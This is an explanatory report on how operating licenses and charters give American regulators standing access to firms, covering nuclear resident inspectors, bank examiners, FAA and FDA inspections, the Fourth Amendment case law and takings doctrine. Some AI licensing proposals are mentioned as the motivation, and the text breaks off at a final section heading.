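# Operating licenses and charters as the legal basis for regulators' standing access to private firms

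## What does it mean for a license to carry a right of access?

An operating license is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. In American nuclear power, banking and aircraft manufacture, a firm that accepts a license must also let government inspectors in, often whenever they choose to come. Drug makers have a similar duty, but its legal basis is different. Since 2023 some lawmakers and researchers have proposed licensing the companies that train the most capable AI models, so it is useful to know how the older regimes secure access for inspectors.

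A federal workplace-safety inspector needs the manager's permission to enter an ordinary furniture factory, or a judge's warrant if the manager refuses. At a nuclear power plant, the inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors, already has a badge and a desk. The NRC's inspection rule, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, requires the plant's owner to provide a rent-free office on request, with heat, light and cleaning. For a site with one reactor, the suggested size is 250 square feet, enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting colleagues, and the office must have visual and acoustic privacy. After showing identification and meeting the site's security and radiation rules, the inspector has "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not tell one another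 that the inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Nobody at the plant agrees to any of this on the day. The owner agreed to it, in effect, by taking the license.

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the text of the US statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, counts permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licenses. A charter is the license that creates a bank as a legal entity and lets it do banking business. In aviation, the usual term is "certificate". A production certificate, for example, is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval for a manufacturer to build aircraft or parts to an approved design under an approved quality system. A license condition is a duty that the holder must meet to keep the license. Standing access is a regulator's continuing right to enter at any time without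 a court's permission or a new reason.

### Four routes into a private firm

The simplest way for a regulator to gain access is to ask for the firm's consent on the day. This requires no legal power, but the firm can refuse, limit the visit to one building, or withdraw its consent partway through.

A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or to testify. It does not give an inspector the right to enter the firm. The agency has to describe what it wants, so it tends to see only what it already knew to ask for, and the firm can contest the order in court before complying.

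An administrative warrant is a court's permission for a regulatory inspection. To get one, the agency has to show less than the police must show for a criminal search. A neutral plan for choosing which firms to inspect can be enough, without any sign that this particular firm has done wrong. The drawback is that getting a warrant takes time, and a firm that has just turned an inspector away knows to expect an inspection.

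Under standing access, the firm and the government agree on inspectors' right to enter when the firm takes the license. An inspector who arrives three years later on a Sunday night does not have to negotiate entry.

Actual regimes do not always fit one of these routes neatly, and drug inspection is the best example. The U.S. Code authorizes officers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to enter any factory that makes, processes, packs or holds drugs for interstate commerce. The statute does not require suspicion or mention a warrant, so the right is a standing one. But officers exercise it through separate inspections. They must show credentials, give written notice and enter at reasonable times. Each inspection needs its own notice, which covers every entry made during that inspection, and the officers must finish with "reasonable promptness".

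In practice, drug and food firms nearly always let the FDA in. According to the FDA Law Blog, the agency carried out more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal 1988 and asked the Justice Department to obtain a warrant in only twelve cases, fewer than one in 1,600. The figure is old, and it counts requests for warrants, not refusals. It is also not good evidence that firms would be as willing to admit inspectors without the statute, since the managers knew that the law supported the inspectors.

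The FDA also has a power similar to a subpoena. It may ask a drug or device maker for records before an inspection or in place of one, and the firm must supply them at its own expense. The request must describe the records and give a reason for asking. Congress specified that this power does not replace the power to inspect, so a firm cannot refuse an inspection on the grounds that it has already supplied records.

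### The parts of a working regime

The right of access depends on a ban on operating without the license. If a firm could decline the license and keep operating, the duty to admit inspectors would bind only firms that chose to accept it.

The duty to admit inspectors usually starts before the license exists. The NRC's rule covers license applicants as well as holders, and so does the FAA's production rule, *Inspections and tests* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Inspection and tests* likewise requires a firm that only wants approval for a new aircraft design to allow the FAA to make any inspection, and any flight or ground test, needed to check compliance. The government has the most leverage at the application stage, because an agency that cannot see what it needs to see can decline to issue the license without having to shut down a running business.

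A duty of this kind can exist without a license. In the drug statute, Congress attached it to making drugs. A license adds a check before the activity begins and gives the firm something valuable that the government can later take away.

A regime also has to define what inspectors may see, and these definitions differ widely. Bank examiners have the broadest access. The statute on national banks, which appears as the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, gives them power to examine "all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. The NRC may inspect records, premises, activities and nuclear materials, but only so far as they relate to the license and the purposes of the nuclear statutes. FAA inspectors may examine a manufacturer's quality system, facilities, technical data and products, and may watch tests. Their access extends to suppliers' factories,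 which matters because suppliers make much of an aircraft.

The drug statute defines the limits of access in the most detail. In a plant that makes drugs for human use, inspectors may examine all records, processes and controls that bear on whether the product breaks the law. The statute excludes financial data, pricing data, sales data other than shipment records, most personnel data, and research data, except where it relates to new drugs and certain other products that already carry reporting duties. It also doesn't give inspectors the bank examiner's power to question people under oath. A "right of access" may therefore give an FDA officer and a bank examiner quite different kinds of knowledge.

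For a license to carry a right of access, a firm that refuses access must face a penalty. The obvious penalty is withdrawal of the license, but that is severe, so regimes also provide for fines, orders and temporary suspensions. The penalty can also apply to the firm's products. The U.S. Code's *Inspection of foreign food facilities* requires the U.S. government to refuse entry to food from a foreign plant if the plant's owner or its home government will not admit American inspectors. The United States has no license to revoke and cannot force entry, but the plant still loses its American customers.

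Finally, someone has to pay for the inspectors' access. For a resident inspector's office, the plant supplies the room and the janitor, while the NRC buys the furniture, supplies and communication equipment. Salaries are a larger expense, and regimes differ on whether taxpayers or the inspected firms pay them.

### Where the duty is written down

The duty to admit inspectors can be written into a statute, a general rule, or a single firm's license, and who can change it depends on where it is written.

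Congress itself wrote the access duty for banks and drug plants, but it gave the agencies that regulate reactors and aircraft factories broader powers, and those agencies wrote the detail. The NRC's rule dates from 1956, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2014) records revisions in 1979, 1987, 1988, 2007, 2008 and 2010. The agency could make each change by rulemaking, without a vote in Congress.

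Under the Administrative Procedure Act, conditioning or modifying a license is "licensing", which is a form of adjudication, the process by which an agency decides a particular case. An agency can therefore add a special access term to one firm's license without rewriting the rule for the whole industry. However, it must deal with that firm's objections and repeat the process for each additional firm.

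Below all of these is ordinary agency practice, which the head of the agency can change with a memorandum. Bank supervision in 2026 illustrates the difference. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters national banks, must conduct a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the OCC could extend that to 18 months for sound banks with assets under $3 billion. In September 2026 the OCC raised the threshold to $6 billion under a new act of Congress, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act. Newsroom America's summary of the OCC's release put the number of newly eligible institutions at about 50. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* gives a figure of nearly 200 banks for the banking agencies' joint rule.

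The Comptroller can make other cuts to examinations under the existing statute, which tells him to examine banks "as often as" he thinks necessary and leaves most of the rest to his judgment. In a speech, the head of the OCC (2026) reported that the bureau had dropped examination activities "not required by statute or regulation". In written testimony to Congress, the OCC (2026) listed workday limits on examinations among its reforms for community banks. In late September, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* that Comptroller Jonathan Gould was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. A later Comptroller could lift those limits as quickly as Gould set them.

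### Entry, presence and orders

A regulator can have a right of access to a firm without keeping staff there. The law on bank examiners' access has barely changed, but the practice of stationing them at banks has. An older OCC handbook describes examiners who work full-time at the largest banks because those banks are so vast in scope. In December 2013 the OCC released a review that it had commissioned from senior supervisors from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund. American Banker covered it under the headline *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. The OCC then planned to reduce the number of on-site examiners at big banks and move its top experts to reviews across the industry, which required no change to examiners' legal powers. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*, which reported the plan, counted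 about 620 examiners in the large-bank program at the time.

A regulator can also keep inspectors on site while inspecting less. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced an estimated 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, the routine minimum for reactors, while promising to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the total includes savings made in 2025 and proposed savings in security inspections, and that inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are sufficient. The NRC argues that plants have performed well for many years and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. That may be right, but a count of resident inspectors would not show the cut.

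Staffing of this kind is easier to change than the access rule. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) issued a change notice to its inspection manual that rewrote the description of its resident inspector program to reflect changes in site staffing. Inspectors who stay at one site for a long time may grow too comfortable with the people they inspect, a known risk that agencies limit by rotating them. Later that month the NRC (2026) raised the maximum tour for resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants from seven years to ten and added guidance on objectivity.

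The FAA plans its oversight around visits. Under *Order 8120.23B*, its instructions for supervising manufacturers, the agency assesses the risk at each manufacturer and carries out several types of audit.

The right to inspect a firm does not always include the power to make it change anything. Before leaving a plant, an FDA officer must give the person in charge a written report of any conditions that suggest contaminated or unsanitary goods, but the inspection statute attaches no order to that report. Bank examiners have a stronger tool called a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank correct a problem. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, issued a rule that ties these demands more closely to material financial risk and gives less weight to faults of policy, process or paperwork. According to Mondaq's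 *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026), the rule is likely to significantly reform how the agencies use their most common supervisory tools. Examiners may still read everything in the bank, but they will have fewer grounds for insisting that it change what they find.

### Four American regimes compared

| | Permission | Access rule | Who is present | Consequence of refusal | Funding |
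|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plants** | NRC operating license | "Immediate unfettered access" | At least two resident inspectors per operating plant | Fines, suspension, revocation | Mostly fees on licensees |
| **National banks** | OCC charter | "All the affairs of the bank" | Visiting teams; dedicated examiners for the largest banks | Penalties, orders, at worst loss of charter | Assessments on banks |
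| **Aircraft makers** | FAA production certificate | Facilities, data, products and tests, suppliers included | FAA staff on risk-based audits | Fines, suspension or revocation of certificate | Appropriations, largely from aviation taxes |
| **Drug makers** | Product approval and plant registration | Entry at reasonable times, with credentials and notice | Usually nobody between inspections | Criminal offense; drugs count as adulterated | Appropriations and industry fees |

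## Why can inspectors enter some licensed businesses without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows a judge to issue a search warrant only on probable cause, which in a criminal case means good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court applies the amendment to business premises as well as homes, so a workplace-safety inspector who is refused entry to a furniture factory needs a warrant from a judge.

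A license can remove the need for a warrant only if the government closely regulates the industry and the law authorizing the inspections limits them. The Supreme Court worked out these requirements in eight cases between 1967 and 2015.

### The warrant rule, and a remark about licensing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) began with a routine housing inspection in San Francisco. The building's manager told the inspector that the ground-floor tenant was living in the back of his premises, which the building's permit allegedly did not allow. The tenant refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city had him arrested.

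San Francisco argued that its inspectors were not looking for criminals and that a judge would approve their requests automatically. The Court replied that, without a warrant, the occupant cannot know whether the inspector has proper authority or what its limits are, and can find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. The Court therefore required an administrative warrant, which the city could get by showing that it had reasonably judged that conditions in the area called for inspection. Inspectors should normally ask to come in first and seek a warrant only if the occupant refuses.

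The building in *Camara* was licensed, and its operator paid an annual fee, partly to cover the cost of inspections that the city had to make at least once a year. The license did not affect the outcome, and the tenant did not hold it anyway.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to let in a fire inspector on a city-wide round, and a court convicted him and gave him a suspended $100 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that a firm can challenge a subpoena for its papers before it suffers any penalty, so it should have at least that much protection against an inspector who wants to walk through the building.

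The Court then added that it did not question "licensing programs which require inspections prior to operating a business or marketing a product". Courts would have to judge challenges to such programs case by case. The remark covers only inspections made before a business opens or a product is sold. Checking a new restaurant's kitchen before it opens requires much less access than a right to return at any time. When the Court returned to the remark in 1970, it referred to licensing programs requiring inspection and left out the words about inspecting before the business opens.

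Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in *See* and *Camara*, predicted that many more people would refuse inspectors entry. In San Francisco, where the law required householders to admit inspectors, fewer than ten refused in 1965–1966, while the city inspected more than 62,000 apartments, hotels and dwellings. In Portland, Oregon, where the program was voluntary, inspectors found someone at home on 16,171 calls and were refused entry on 2,540, about one in six. The comparison is rough because it covers two different cities and mostly homes, but it suggests that very low refusal rates depend partly on a legal duty to admit inspectors.

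### Liquor, guns, and then everyone else

The exception for regulated industries began with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case that the government lost. Federal agents visited a New York caterer who held a state liquor license and a federal liquor dealer's tax stamp, and they wanted to see a locked storeroom. The company's president refused to open it and asked for a warrant. The agents said they did not need one, and one of them broke the lock.

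The Court agreed that Congress could have authorized the agents to break the lock without a warrant. Governments had inspected liquor sellers for centuries. England passed a law allowing inspections in 1660, Massachusetts in 1692, and Congress in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But Congress had instead set a $500 forfeit for a dealer who refused entry, so the agents needed a warrant to force their way in.

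Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out in dissent that the $500 fine for refusing entry was then the price of four or five cases of spirits. A dealer with a large illegal stock would pay the fine and keep inspectors out. The majority rejected his reading of the statute, but his point about designing inspection laws is hard to fault.

*United States v. Biswell* (1972) applied the exception to firearms. A pawnshop operator with a federal license to sell sporting guns unlocked his storeroom after a Treasury agent showed him the statute that allowed the inspection. The Court upheld the search even though federal control of guns was much newer than federal control of liquor. It thought frequent, unannounced inspections were essential and that requiring warrants could easily frustrate them. The Court also relied on the license. In a passage later quoted in *New York v. Burger* (1987), it said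 that a dealer who "chooses to engage in this pervasively regulated business" and accepts a federal license knows that inspections will follow.

The government then tried to extend the exception to almost the whole economy. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let federal inspectors into workplaces of all kinds. When an inspector asked to see the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, the owner, Bill Barlow, refused. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court sided with Barlow. It held that the exception was for closely regulated industries, and that being subject to wage and hour rules that apply to nearly every employer did not make a business closely regulated. The Court was not persuaded that inspectors would lose the element of surprise, because after a refusal they could get a warrant *ex parte* (without telling the business) and return unannounced.

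*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) dealt with mines and stone quarries. Quarries had no long history of federal inspection, so the owners argued that the exception could not cover them. The Court answered that the age of the rules matters less than how pervasive and regular they are. If age were the only test, it wrote, inspectors could never enter a nuclear plant without a warrant, because the industry was new. This remark was not a ruling on reactors, but it does show that a new and dangerous industry need not wait decades for the exception to apply. That issue would arise immediately under any license for frontier AI developers.

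### A law that passed: the Brooklyn junkyard

*Burger* turned these rulings into a test. A court first asks whether the business belongs to a closely regulated industry. If it does, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable when three conditions hold:

- The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the scheme.
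- The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. The law must tell the owner that inspections will come and what they will cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

Joseph Burger took old cars apart in an open yard in Brooklyn. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers arrived and asked for his license and his "police book", the record of cars and parts that New York law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied vehicle identification numbers, ran them through a police computer and found stolen vehicles.

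The Court found that dismantling cars was a closely regulated business in New York. Dismantlers could not lawfully operate without registering and paying a fee. They also had to keep the book, display their registration number and open their records and stock to the police, or face criminal penalties. The registration law dated only from 1973 and its inspection clause from 1979, but New York City and Brooklyn had regulated junk shops for at least 140 years, and the Court saw the car yard as a modern branch of that trade.

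The state could easily show its interest, since thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in New York in 1976, with losses above $225 million. The Court noted that frequent, unannounced inspections were necessary because stolen parts pass quickly through a yard. The statute also worked as a substitute for a warrant. It identified who could inspect, limited visits to business hours, and specified that inspectors could examine the records and the vehicles and parts that the records were supposed to cover.

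The Court was rather generous to the state on some of these points. It accepted a statute that put no cap on the number of visits and a trial record that did not explain why the police had picked Burger's yard that day. It also accepted police officers doing the inspecting and finding evidence of ordinary crimes, because the scheme had a real administrative purpose of its own.

Justice William Brennan objected that a fee, a sign and a record book did not amount to close regulation. New York City imposed similar or stricter rules on bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and sidewalk cafes. He also argued that the state could not use the inspections themselves as proof that it regulated the trade closely enough to justify them, which he called bootstrapping. The majority did not fully answer this objection. It replied that the number of pages of regulation does not settle the matter, and that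 the test is whether an owner "cannot help but be aware" that inspections will come.

### A law that failed: the Los Angeles hotel register

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, cars, room numbers and payment details, and to show these records to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

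Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated because they had to hold a license, collect a tax, post their rates and change the sheets between guests. The Court disagreed. Every business in the city needs a license, and the other rules were closer to the general employment laws in *Barlow's* than to a comprehensive regulatory scheme.

The majority still applied the rest of the *Burger* test. It assumed that the city's interest in accurate registers was substantial enough, but found searches on demand unnecessary because an officer who wanted surprise could get an *ex parte* warrant, and one who feared tampering could guard the register until a hearing. It also found that the ordinance was no substitute for a warrant because it left officers free to decide which hotels to search and how often, whereas the mining law in *Dewey* required inspections at least four times a year.

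In *Patel*, the Court wrote that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It said each posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", while running a hotel did not. After the ruling, a license alone isn't enough to justify inspections without warrants. The government also has to show that a detailed body of rules is aimed at that industry, and probably that the industry is inherently dangerous.

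Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Los Angeles v. Patel*, thought it meant little that the Supreme Court had applied the exception to the warrant requirement to only four industries, because the Court chooses which cases to hear. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had applied it to pharmacies, nursing homes, day-care centers, commercial fishing, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. In his view, the exception depends on what people expect when they enter a line of work, not on how dangerous the work is.

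A reactor or a mine qualifies under both accounts, but the two would treat some other industries very differently. A barbershop might qualify under Scalia's account, if at all, but not under the majority's. A new industry that is plainly dangerous but has few rules has a stronger case under the majority's account, although it would still need more rules to qualify.

On the day of the decision, Little wrote in *Opinion analysis* that the Court appeared to be narrowing its earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries. Federal appeals courts have since ruled both ways on whether particular industries qualify. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit refused to treat medicine as a whole as closely regulated, even though every doctor needs a license. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit still treated massage parlors as closely regulated.

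For businesses outside the exception, *Patel* requires "precompliance review", which means a firm must have the chance to put its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. This need not burden the government much. A subpoena that the officer fills in on the spot is enough if the firm can contest it. A Justice Department report from 2002 counted about 335 federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas. But a subpoena is much less useful to an agency that wants its staff to walk the premises than to a police officer who wants to read a guest list.

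### Has the licensee consented?

Many people would justify inspections more simply, by saying that the firm agreed to them. If that were right, a court would not need to decide whether the industry is closely regulated, because a person who consents to a search cannot object to the lack of a warrant.

The argument has four premises. The firm has no right to carry on the activity without permission. The government could refuse permission altogether, so it may also grant it on terms. The firm knew the terms when it applied, and by applying, it freely accepted them.

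*Burger* does not fit the theory that businesses consent to inspection by accepting a license. Joseph Burger had never applied for a license, so he had never accepted any terms, yet the Court upheld the inspection of his yard. The exception to the warrant requirement applied because of his trade and the statute that governed it. *Biswell* does mention the dealer's acceptance of a license, but as evidence of what he knew and expected, which is a weaker claim than consent. That claim also has a problem, because if a warning is enough to lower people's expectations of privacy, the government could search anyone after giving sufficient notice.

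A more general objection is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which holds that the government may not require people to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a permit. In *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926), a firm hauled citrus fruit under a private contract. California would let it use the public roads for this only if it took on the duties of a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone. The Court struck the requirement down. Even if the state could have barred the trucks from its roads entirely, that power did not let it impose any terms it liked, and it could not make the firm give up a constitutional right in order to use them.

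Later cases set out what a permissible condition looks like, though they come from disputes over land:

- In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house, and the state demanded that the public be free to cross their beach. The Court required a real link, or nexus, between the condition and the harm that would have justified refusing the permit. It found none.
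- In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city wanted part of a store owner's land for a greenway and a bicycle path before it would let her expand. The Court added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's impact.
- *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both requirements to demands for money, and to cases in which the agency refuses the permit because the applicant will not agree.
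- *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) established that a condition does not escape this scrutiny merely because a legislature imposed it by general law.

Defenders of license conditions can rightly reply that a duty to let inspectors into a reactor serves the same purpose as the reactor license, so the nexus is obvious. It would be missing if the government made the owner open an unrelated business or a family home. They can also argue that a firm gives up nothing when the search would be reasonable under the *Burger* test anyway. This is correct, but it makes the consent unnecessary, because the search would be lawful without it.

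Lower courts are still contesting whether a business consents to warrantless inspections by applying for a license. Kansas law treats an application for a kennel license as consent to inspection. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the owners of a kennel for bird dogs argued that the state could not require them to accept routine warrantless inspections as a condition of their license. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim. The ruling came at an early stage and did not strike down the law, but it shows that a statute declaring that applicants have consented may not be enough to end a lawsuit.

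### Does the government have to pay for the access?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the right to keep people out is part of owning property. A firm could therefore accept that an inspection is a reasonable search and still claim compensation for it.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) made this argument look stronger. California had given union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court ruled that this was a physical taking, even though the organizers never occupied the land permanently. Taken alone, that reasoning could also cover visits by bank examiners or FDA officers.

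The majority in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* excluded most inspections from its rule that government-authorized entry onto private land is a taking. A search that the Fourth Amendment permits is not a taking, because landowners never had the right to keep out a lawful search. The government may also require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, license or registration, if the condition meets the *Nollan* and *Dolan* requirements. The Court expected ordinary health and safety inspections to meet them easily. California's rule giving union organizers access to farms did not, because the state had not tied that access to any benefit for the farmers or any risk that the farms posed to the public.

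This exception is the best constitutional support for access through a license, but it leaves open what counts as a benefit. In *Nollan*, the Court said that permission to build on one's own land was not a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that selling raisins was not a special privilege for which the government could demand part of the crop, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. So a license is a stronger basis for access when the activity is hazardous or has always depended on government permission than when the government suddenly requires a license for something firms have long done freely.

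Proportionality could also matter more when inspectors are stationed at a business than when they only visit. The rent-free office that a nuclear plant provides for inspectors takes up the owner's space indefinitely. A court would probably still accept this requirement, given the harm a reactor accident can cause, but it would be harder to defend for a less dangerous business.

The information inspectors obtain can be worth more than the space they use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had submitted to register its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that whether their disclosure or use was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so later disclosure or use of data submitted in that period could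 be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because Monsanto knew the agency might use and disclose some of it and received a valuable registration in return.

License drafters should settle confidentiality before the first inspection. A regulator that breaks a promise of secrecy may owe compensation, while one that announces its disclosure rules in advance probably won't, provided the rules are rationally related to a legitimate public purpose.

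### How far a license goes

An agency may inspect a firm without a warrant, and the government may punish the firm for refusing entry, if the industry is closely regulated and the inspection law meets the three *Burger* conditions. A license is strong evidence that the industry is closely regulated, and it gives the owner notice. But a license does not make warrantless inspections lawful if the law lets inspectors go anywhere and look at anything.

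The limits on inspections can take different forms. The junkyard statute restricted officers to business hours. The NRC's rule has no such restriction, which would make little sense for a plant that runs all night. Instead, it allows inspectors to examine only what relates to the license and the nuclear statutes. To examine anything else, they would need the owner's consent, a warrant or some other legal basis.

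After *Colonnade*, whether inspectors may enter by force without a warrant depends on what the legislature authorized. The mining law in *Dewey* did not let inspectors force their way in. If a mine owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could raise objections there. The Court counted this procedure in the law's favor. A dispute over a warrantless inspection may therefore still reach a judge, though by then the firm that refused entry is already violating the law.

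State agencies face a further limit because a state's constitution can protect businesses more than the federal one does. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution, and its ruling covered the same junkyard inspection law the Supreme Court had upheld five years earlier.

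## How did nuclear plants come to give federal inspectors an office on site?

In *Dewey*, the Supreme Court used nuclear power as its example of a new industry that inspectors should be able to enter without a warrant. At the time, the rule that gives inspectors an office at the plant was less than two years old. Congress had provided for reactor inspections in 1954 but left the details to the regulator, which sent inspectors from regional offices for two decades.

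### From the statute to the desk

The rule depends on four provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954:

- Section 101 makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a license from the Commission.
- Section 161(o) lets the Commission demand records and reports from license holders and inspect what they do under the license.
- Section 183 lets the Commission set the terms of every license, and makes each license subject to the Commission's rules.
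- Section 186 lets the Commission revoke a license if the holder breaks the Act, a rule or a license term. It may also revoke if an inspection reveals something that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.

The NRC added resident inspectors and their offices in section 50.70 of its regulations. These sections of the Atomic Energy Act mention neither. Section 183 puts every license holder under the Commission's rules, so the agency could impose the new duty in 1979 on plants licensed years earlier. An owner who locked an inspector out would be breaking a rule, which is a ground for revoking the license under section 186.

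Section 50.70(a) imposes a general duty to allow inspection of anything related to the license. It covers only the Commission's representatives, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency need a separate rule.

Paragraph (b), which the NRC added in 1979, covers the office and inspectors' access. The room must be for the inspectors' exclusive use, which lets workers report faults without a manager listening. The rule only suggests a size, but a senior NRC official must approve the room, so a plant cannot comply by offering one that is too small. A site with several reactors may have to supply more space.

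The resident inspectors assigned to a site have a right to "immediate unfettered access", as do any other inspectors whom the NRC's regional head names as likely to inspect it. Their access matches that of regular employees, so the plant cannot require an escort where its own staff can go without one.

Unlike the rest of section 50.70, the ban on announcing an inspector's arrival or presence applies only to power reactors. It binds contractors as well as employees. The text that the staff sent to the Commissioners in 1979 did not include it. The section was last amended in November 2019, and its wording in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026 matched FindLaw's copy from a year earlier.

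### Twenty-six letters

The NRC decided in 1977 to station inspectors at plants and began a revised inspection program around them in mid-1978. In May 1978 it proposed the rule on offices and access, and 26 utilities, manufacturers, law firms and others sent comments. A year later the acting head of the NRC's inspection office submitted the final text to the Commissioners. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis, 1979) includes a summary of every letter and the staff's answers.

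The draft press release said the program was meant to let inspectors see more of the work directly, be on hand if there was an accident, and make unannounced inspections more easily. Baltimore Gas & Electric disputed all three purposes and thought resident inspectors would duplicate its own quality assurance department. The staff replied that the NRC had considered such concerns before adopting the program and remained convinced of its value.

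Sixteen of the 26 objected to the size of the office. The proposed rule had set a minimum of 250 square feet inside the plant's office complex, or 300 in a separate trailer, which would also need toilets and any necessary emergency alarms. Omaha Public Power District pointed out that a manager at its Fort Calhoun plant had less space. Commonwealth Edison made a similar complaint about its department heads' offices. The staff conceded this point and turned the minimum into a guide, asking only that the room be comparable with other offices at the site.

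Ten letters raised the issue of rent, but the NRC still required owners to provide the office for free. Florida Power & Light argued that this was a taking of private property without compensation, and General Atomics compared it to quartering troops. Others wanted a credit against their license fees. The NRC staff asked the agency's lawyers to review the legal basis again, and the lawyers stood by their original opinion. The staff considered supplying a room essentially the same as any other safety expense the NRC imposed on owners.

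That reply would be less convincing after *Cedar Point*, and the NRC would do better to rely on the exception for access that comes with a license.

The NRC received eight letters of objection to the access clause. Rochester Gas & Electric suggested that inspectors should not need access when the plant staff who could answer their questions were unavailable. United Nuclear did not want inspectors walking unescorted among its trade secrets. The NRC staff refused to limit access to proprietary information, because the law requires federal employees to keep it confidential and the NRC checks inspection reports for it before publication. But the NRC staff adopted the comparison between inspectors' access and that of regular employees, which several companies had asked for.

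Two small drafting changes strengthened the clause. The staff added "unfettered" to the proposed rule's "immediate access", which made it clearer that inspectors could go without an escort. The NRC's policy office also noticed that "the assigned inspector" might let a plant with two resident inspectors admit only one, so the final text refers to "any" resident inspector assigned to the site.

Florida Power & Light also raised the Fourth Amendment. It cited *Barlow's*, which the Supreme Court had decided a month earlier, along with *Camara*, *See*, *Colonnade* and *Biswell*. The staff answered that license holders had consented in advance to lawful inspections, and that nuclear power was in any case a pervasively regulated business of the kind *Barlow's* had exempted.

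The consent answer was weak because it assumed the inspections were lawful, which was the point in dispute. The answer about pervasive regulation was much better, and *Dewey* supported it two years later.

### Three Mile Island

The policy office sent its comments on the nearly final rule on March 26, 1979. Two days later, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident therefore did not produce the resident program or the access rule. By May the NRC had assigned residents to 20 power plant sites, and Three Mile Island was not on Davis's list. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on August 16.

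Before the accident, the NRC already planned to eventually place at least one full-time inspector at each operating site. The accident led it to expand the program to at least two per plant.

The case for resident inspectors after the 1979 accident was partly that the government had struggled to learn what was happening inside the plant. An inspector who already knows the building can help with that even if he did not foresee the fault, though this does not show that a resident would have prevented the accident.

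### What a resident can do alone

A resident inspector can walk the plant, watch the control room, read maintenance records, observe tests and question staff at any hour, without asking the NRC's regional office first. An inspector who finds a fault tells the plant's managers and documents it. The NRC then grades findings by color, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. Nearly all are green. The owner has to correct any violation, whatever its color.

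Section 50.70 gives inspectors no power to issue orders. One of the 1978 letters, from the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, asked for a three-person team at each site with authority to shut the plant down if the team found a safety problem. The staff said it would consider the larger team but did not add the shutdown power.

Only the Commission or a senior official acting for it can order a license changed, suspended or revoked. The owner may ask for a hearing, though the order can take effect immediately if safety requires it. The NRC used this power in 1987 to order the Peach Bottom plant to shut down.

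A resident inspector can still stop a reactor indirectly. Each license includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must be working and what the owner must do when it isn't. If an inspector shows that a backup pump has failed, the specifications may require the owner to repair it within a set time or shut down, even without an order from the inspector.

### The same two inspectors, with less to inspect

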